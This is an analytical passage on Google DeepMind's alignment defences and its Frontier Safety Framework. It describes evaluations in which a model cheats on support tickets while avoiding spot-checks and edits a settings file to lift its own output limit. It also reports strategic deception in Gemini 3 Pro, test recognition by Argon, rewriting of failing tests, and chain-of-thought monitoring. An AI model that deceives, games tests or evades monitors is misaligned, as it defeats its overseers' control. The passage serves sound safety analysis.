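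Advice about what works can also reverse. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had favoured adding more alignment research to the pretraining data to make models better at helping with that research. Opinion had since moved towards filtering it out, partly because a model might learn from it how to evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had quickly adopted the earlier advice would now be trying to undo it.

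It is also hard to show that a defence has worked. Shah and Farquhar say that alignment evaluations are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits are practical, but it is unclear how much they reveal about the most serious risks. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be very valuable, but their team considers it nearly intractable. Without such a test, a team proposing a defence can demonstrate its drawbacks to other teams more easily than its benefits.

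The explanation that these methods are immature fits MONA and the more elaborate forms of debate well. It doesn't fit simple measures such as training on examples of honest failure reports, which need only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It is also partly circular, because a method that nobody tries at production scale will stay immature. The debate training experiment of August 2026 reduced that problem, but only for mathematics.

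### Defences that Google may keep private

Part of the gap may exist only in what Google publishes. The safety team had not published most of its empirical debate work by July 2026. Shah and Farquhar also say that most of their team's contributions to mitigations for severe risks are unpublished, though their examples mainly concern misuse.

Google has commercial and security reasons to withhold details about Gemini. It told Stanford's researchers that such details could help competitors or attackers. Mowshowitz likewise thinks trade secrets explain why the Argon safety report is vague about training.

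Shah's remarks about pretraining data suggest a further reason not to publish details, one specific to misalignment. Future models may train on what developers publish, and developers may not want a model to know in detail how they plan to control it. Shah doesn't draw this conclusion himself, and Google DeepMind has published a good deal about how it monitors and controls its models, so any such worry has evidently not led to general secrecy.

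Google's Frontier Safety Framework does not commit it to telling the public how it trains a model against misalignment. Google does aim to share relevant information, which may include mitigation plans, with governments if a model reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

Non-disclosure therefore explains missing detail well, but it is a weaker explanation for missing defences. Google could say that it had used debate to train Gemini without revealing the method, just as it names critic feedback without publishing the rubric. It also has a reason to mention successful safety work, and it says in the Argon report that it expanded its reporting because the risks of frontier models require more transparency.

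### Why Google may have seen no need yet

The 2025 paper was partly a plan for defences that Google could add later. Shah and colleagues wanted an "anytime" approach, with methods that developers could implement quickly if they became necessary. They also warned that precautions based on limited evidence could be unnecessary or even counterproductive. For the models of the time, they considered it enough to show that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, but they said this argument might soon stop applying.

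Shah's view of the risk is consistent with this. He told Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a large effort to prevent it, but that no argument has convinced him to expect it by default. According to Wiblin's summary, Shah expects models to learn to seek short-term reward rather than pursue ambitious long-term goals, because developers currently run RL on tasks lasting a week at most.

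Google applied the argument from limited ability to a released model in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The company reasoned that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. One is basic situational awareness, and the other is stealth at the level of the best humans. It tested each with practical challenges:

- In a stealth challenge, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules. Occasional checks penalise violations, so it has to work out when it can cheat without getting caught.
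- In a situational awareness challenge, a settings file limits how much the model can write at a time. To finish a longer task, it has to notice the limit and edit the file.

Gemini 3 Pro solved few of these challenges and often scored lower than 2.5 Pro, so Google concluded that the model had not reached the relevant threshold. But Google called its approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for how much misalignment risk the company would accept.

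External testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google acknowledged that deceptive behaviour might occasionally affect users, but still considered severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. This is the clearest evidence for the fifth explanation, because Google knew about a misaligned tendency and relied on the model's limited abilities when it assessed the danger.

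That reasoning applies only to severe harm. A model that rewrites a failing test can waste a programmer's time without being exceptionally stealthy, and Google has an ordinary commercial reason to train its models not to do this.

### What Google's safety rules require

Google also relied on being able to read Gemini 3 Pro's chain of thought. Using automated ratings, it judged 99.98 per cent of samples comprehensible and 99.85 per cent informative about the model's output. To keep the reasoning useful, it did not use the thoughts to calculate rewards, apart from length penalties and "some minor exceptions".

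This training choice relates to misalignment, and its evidence grade is "stated for a named model". But it protects a monitor rather than teaching the model better aims. The training measures that Google lists as safeguards in the same report are meant to prevent harmful content and prompt injection.

Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, introduced Tracked Capability Levels for risks that are significant but less than severe, below the existing Critical Capability Levels. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control" without additional safeguards.

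| Model's level | What Google does about misalignment risk | Role of alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Below every threshold | Treats the risk as acceptable | Not required |
| At the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Assesses the remaining risk periodically and adds safeguards if it is unacceptable | One possible safeguard |
| At a critical level for automating or accelerating AI research | Applies stronger safeguards and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable | One possible safeguard |

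Google says only that its safeguards "may include" alignment training, monitoring, auditing and limits on what a model can do, and refers readers to the misalignment chapter of the 2025 paper. So a model could meet the rules through monitoring and restricted access, without any of the training defences that Shah and colleagues propose. Shah expected something like this, telling Wiblin that in the medium term Google would probably argue that Gemini is safe from misalignment in internal use by showing that it can control the model.

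The new version is stricter in that it includes criteria for accepting misalignment risk, which Google lacked for Gemini 3 Pro. But its new tracked level has almost the same definition as a former critical level, so a model with the same abilities now triggers lighter obligations. Google also dropped a higher level for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their reasoning.

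### What changed with Argon

In the Argon safety report, quoted by Mowshowitz, Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, where "unmitigated" means without the safeguards Google has since added. This stops short of admitting that Argon may have reached the level. Even so, Google's argument from limited ability is weaker for Argon than it was for Gemini 3 Pro.

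If a model reaches the tracked level, Google's rules allow two main arguments for releasing it. Google can show that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make its abilities dangerous. The first argument can rest on monitoring alone, but training matters more for the second because it shapes those tendencies.

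For Argon, Google built a platform for monitoring agents and responding to alerts, assessed the risk of losing control of its models, and examined the model's alignment. It also trained Argon to respect boundaries and report failure. The timing of this work fits the idea that Google adds training defences as its models become more capable. It also fits a commercial explanation, because customers have more to lose from an agent that exceeds its limits when they trust it with longer tasks.

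Argon's ability to recognise tests makes the second argument harder to establish. The threshold finding also weakens the case MONA's inventors made for waiting, which depended partly on AI systems posing limited risks. Their other condition, that developers should first improve monitoring, still gives Google a reason to put monitors ahead of MONA.
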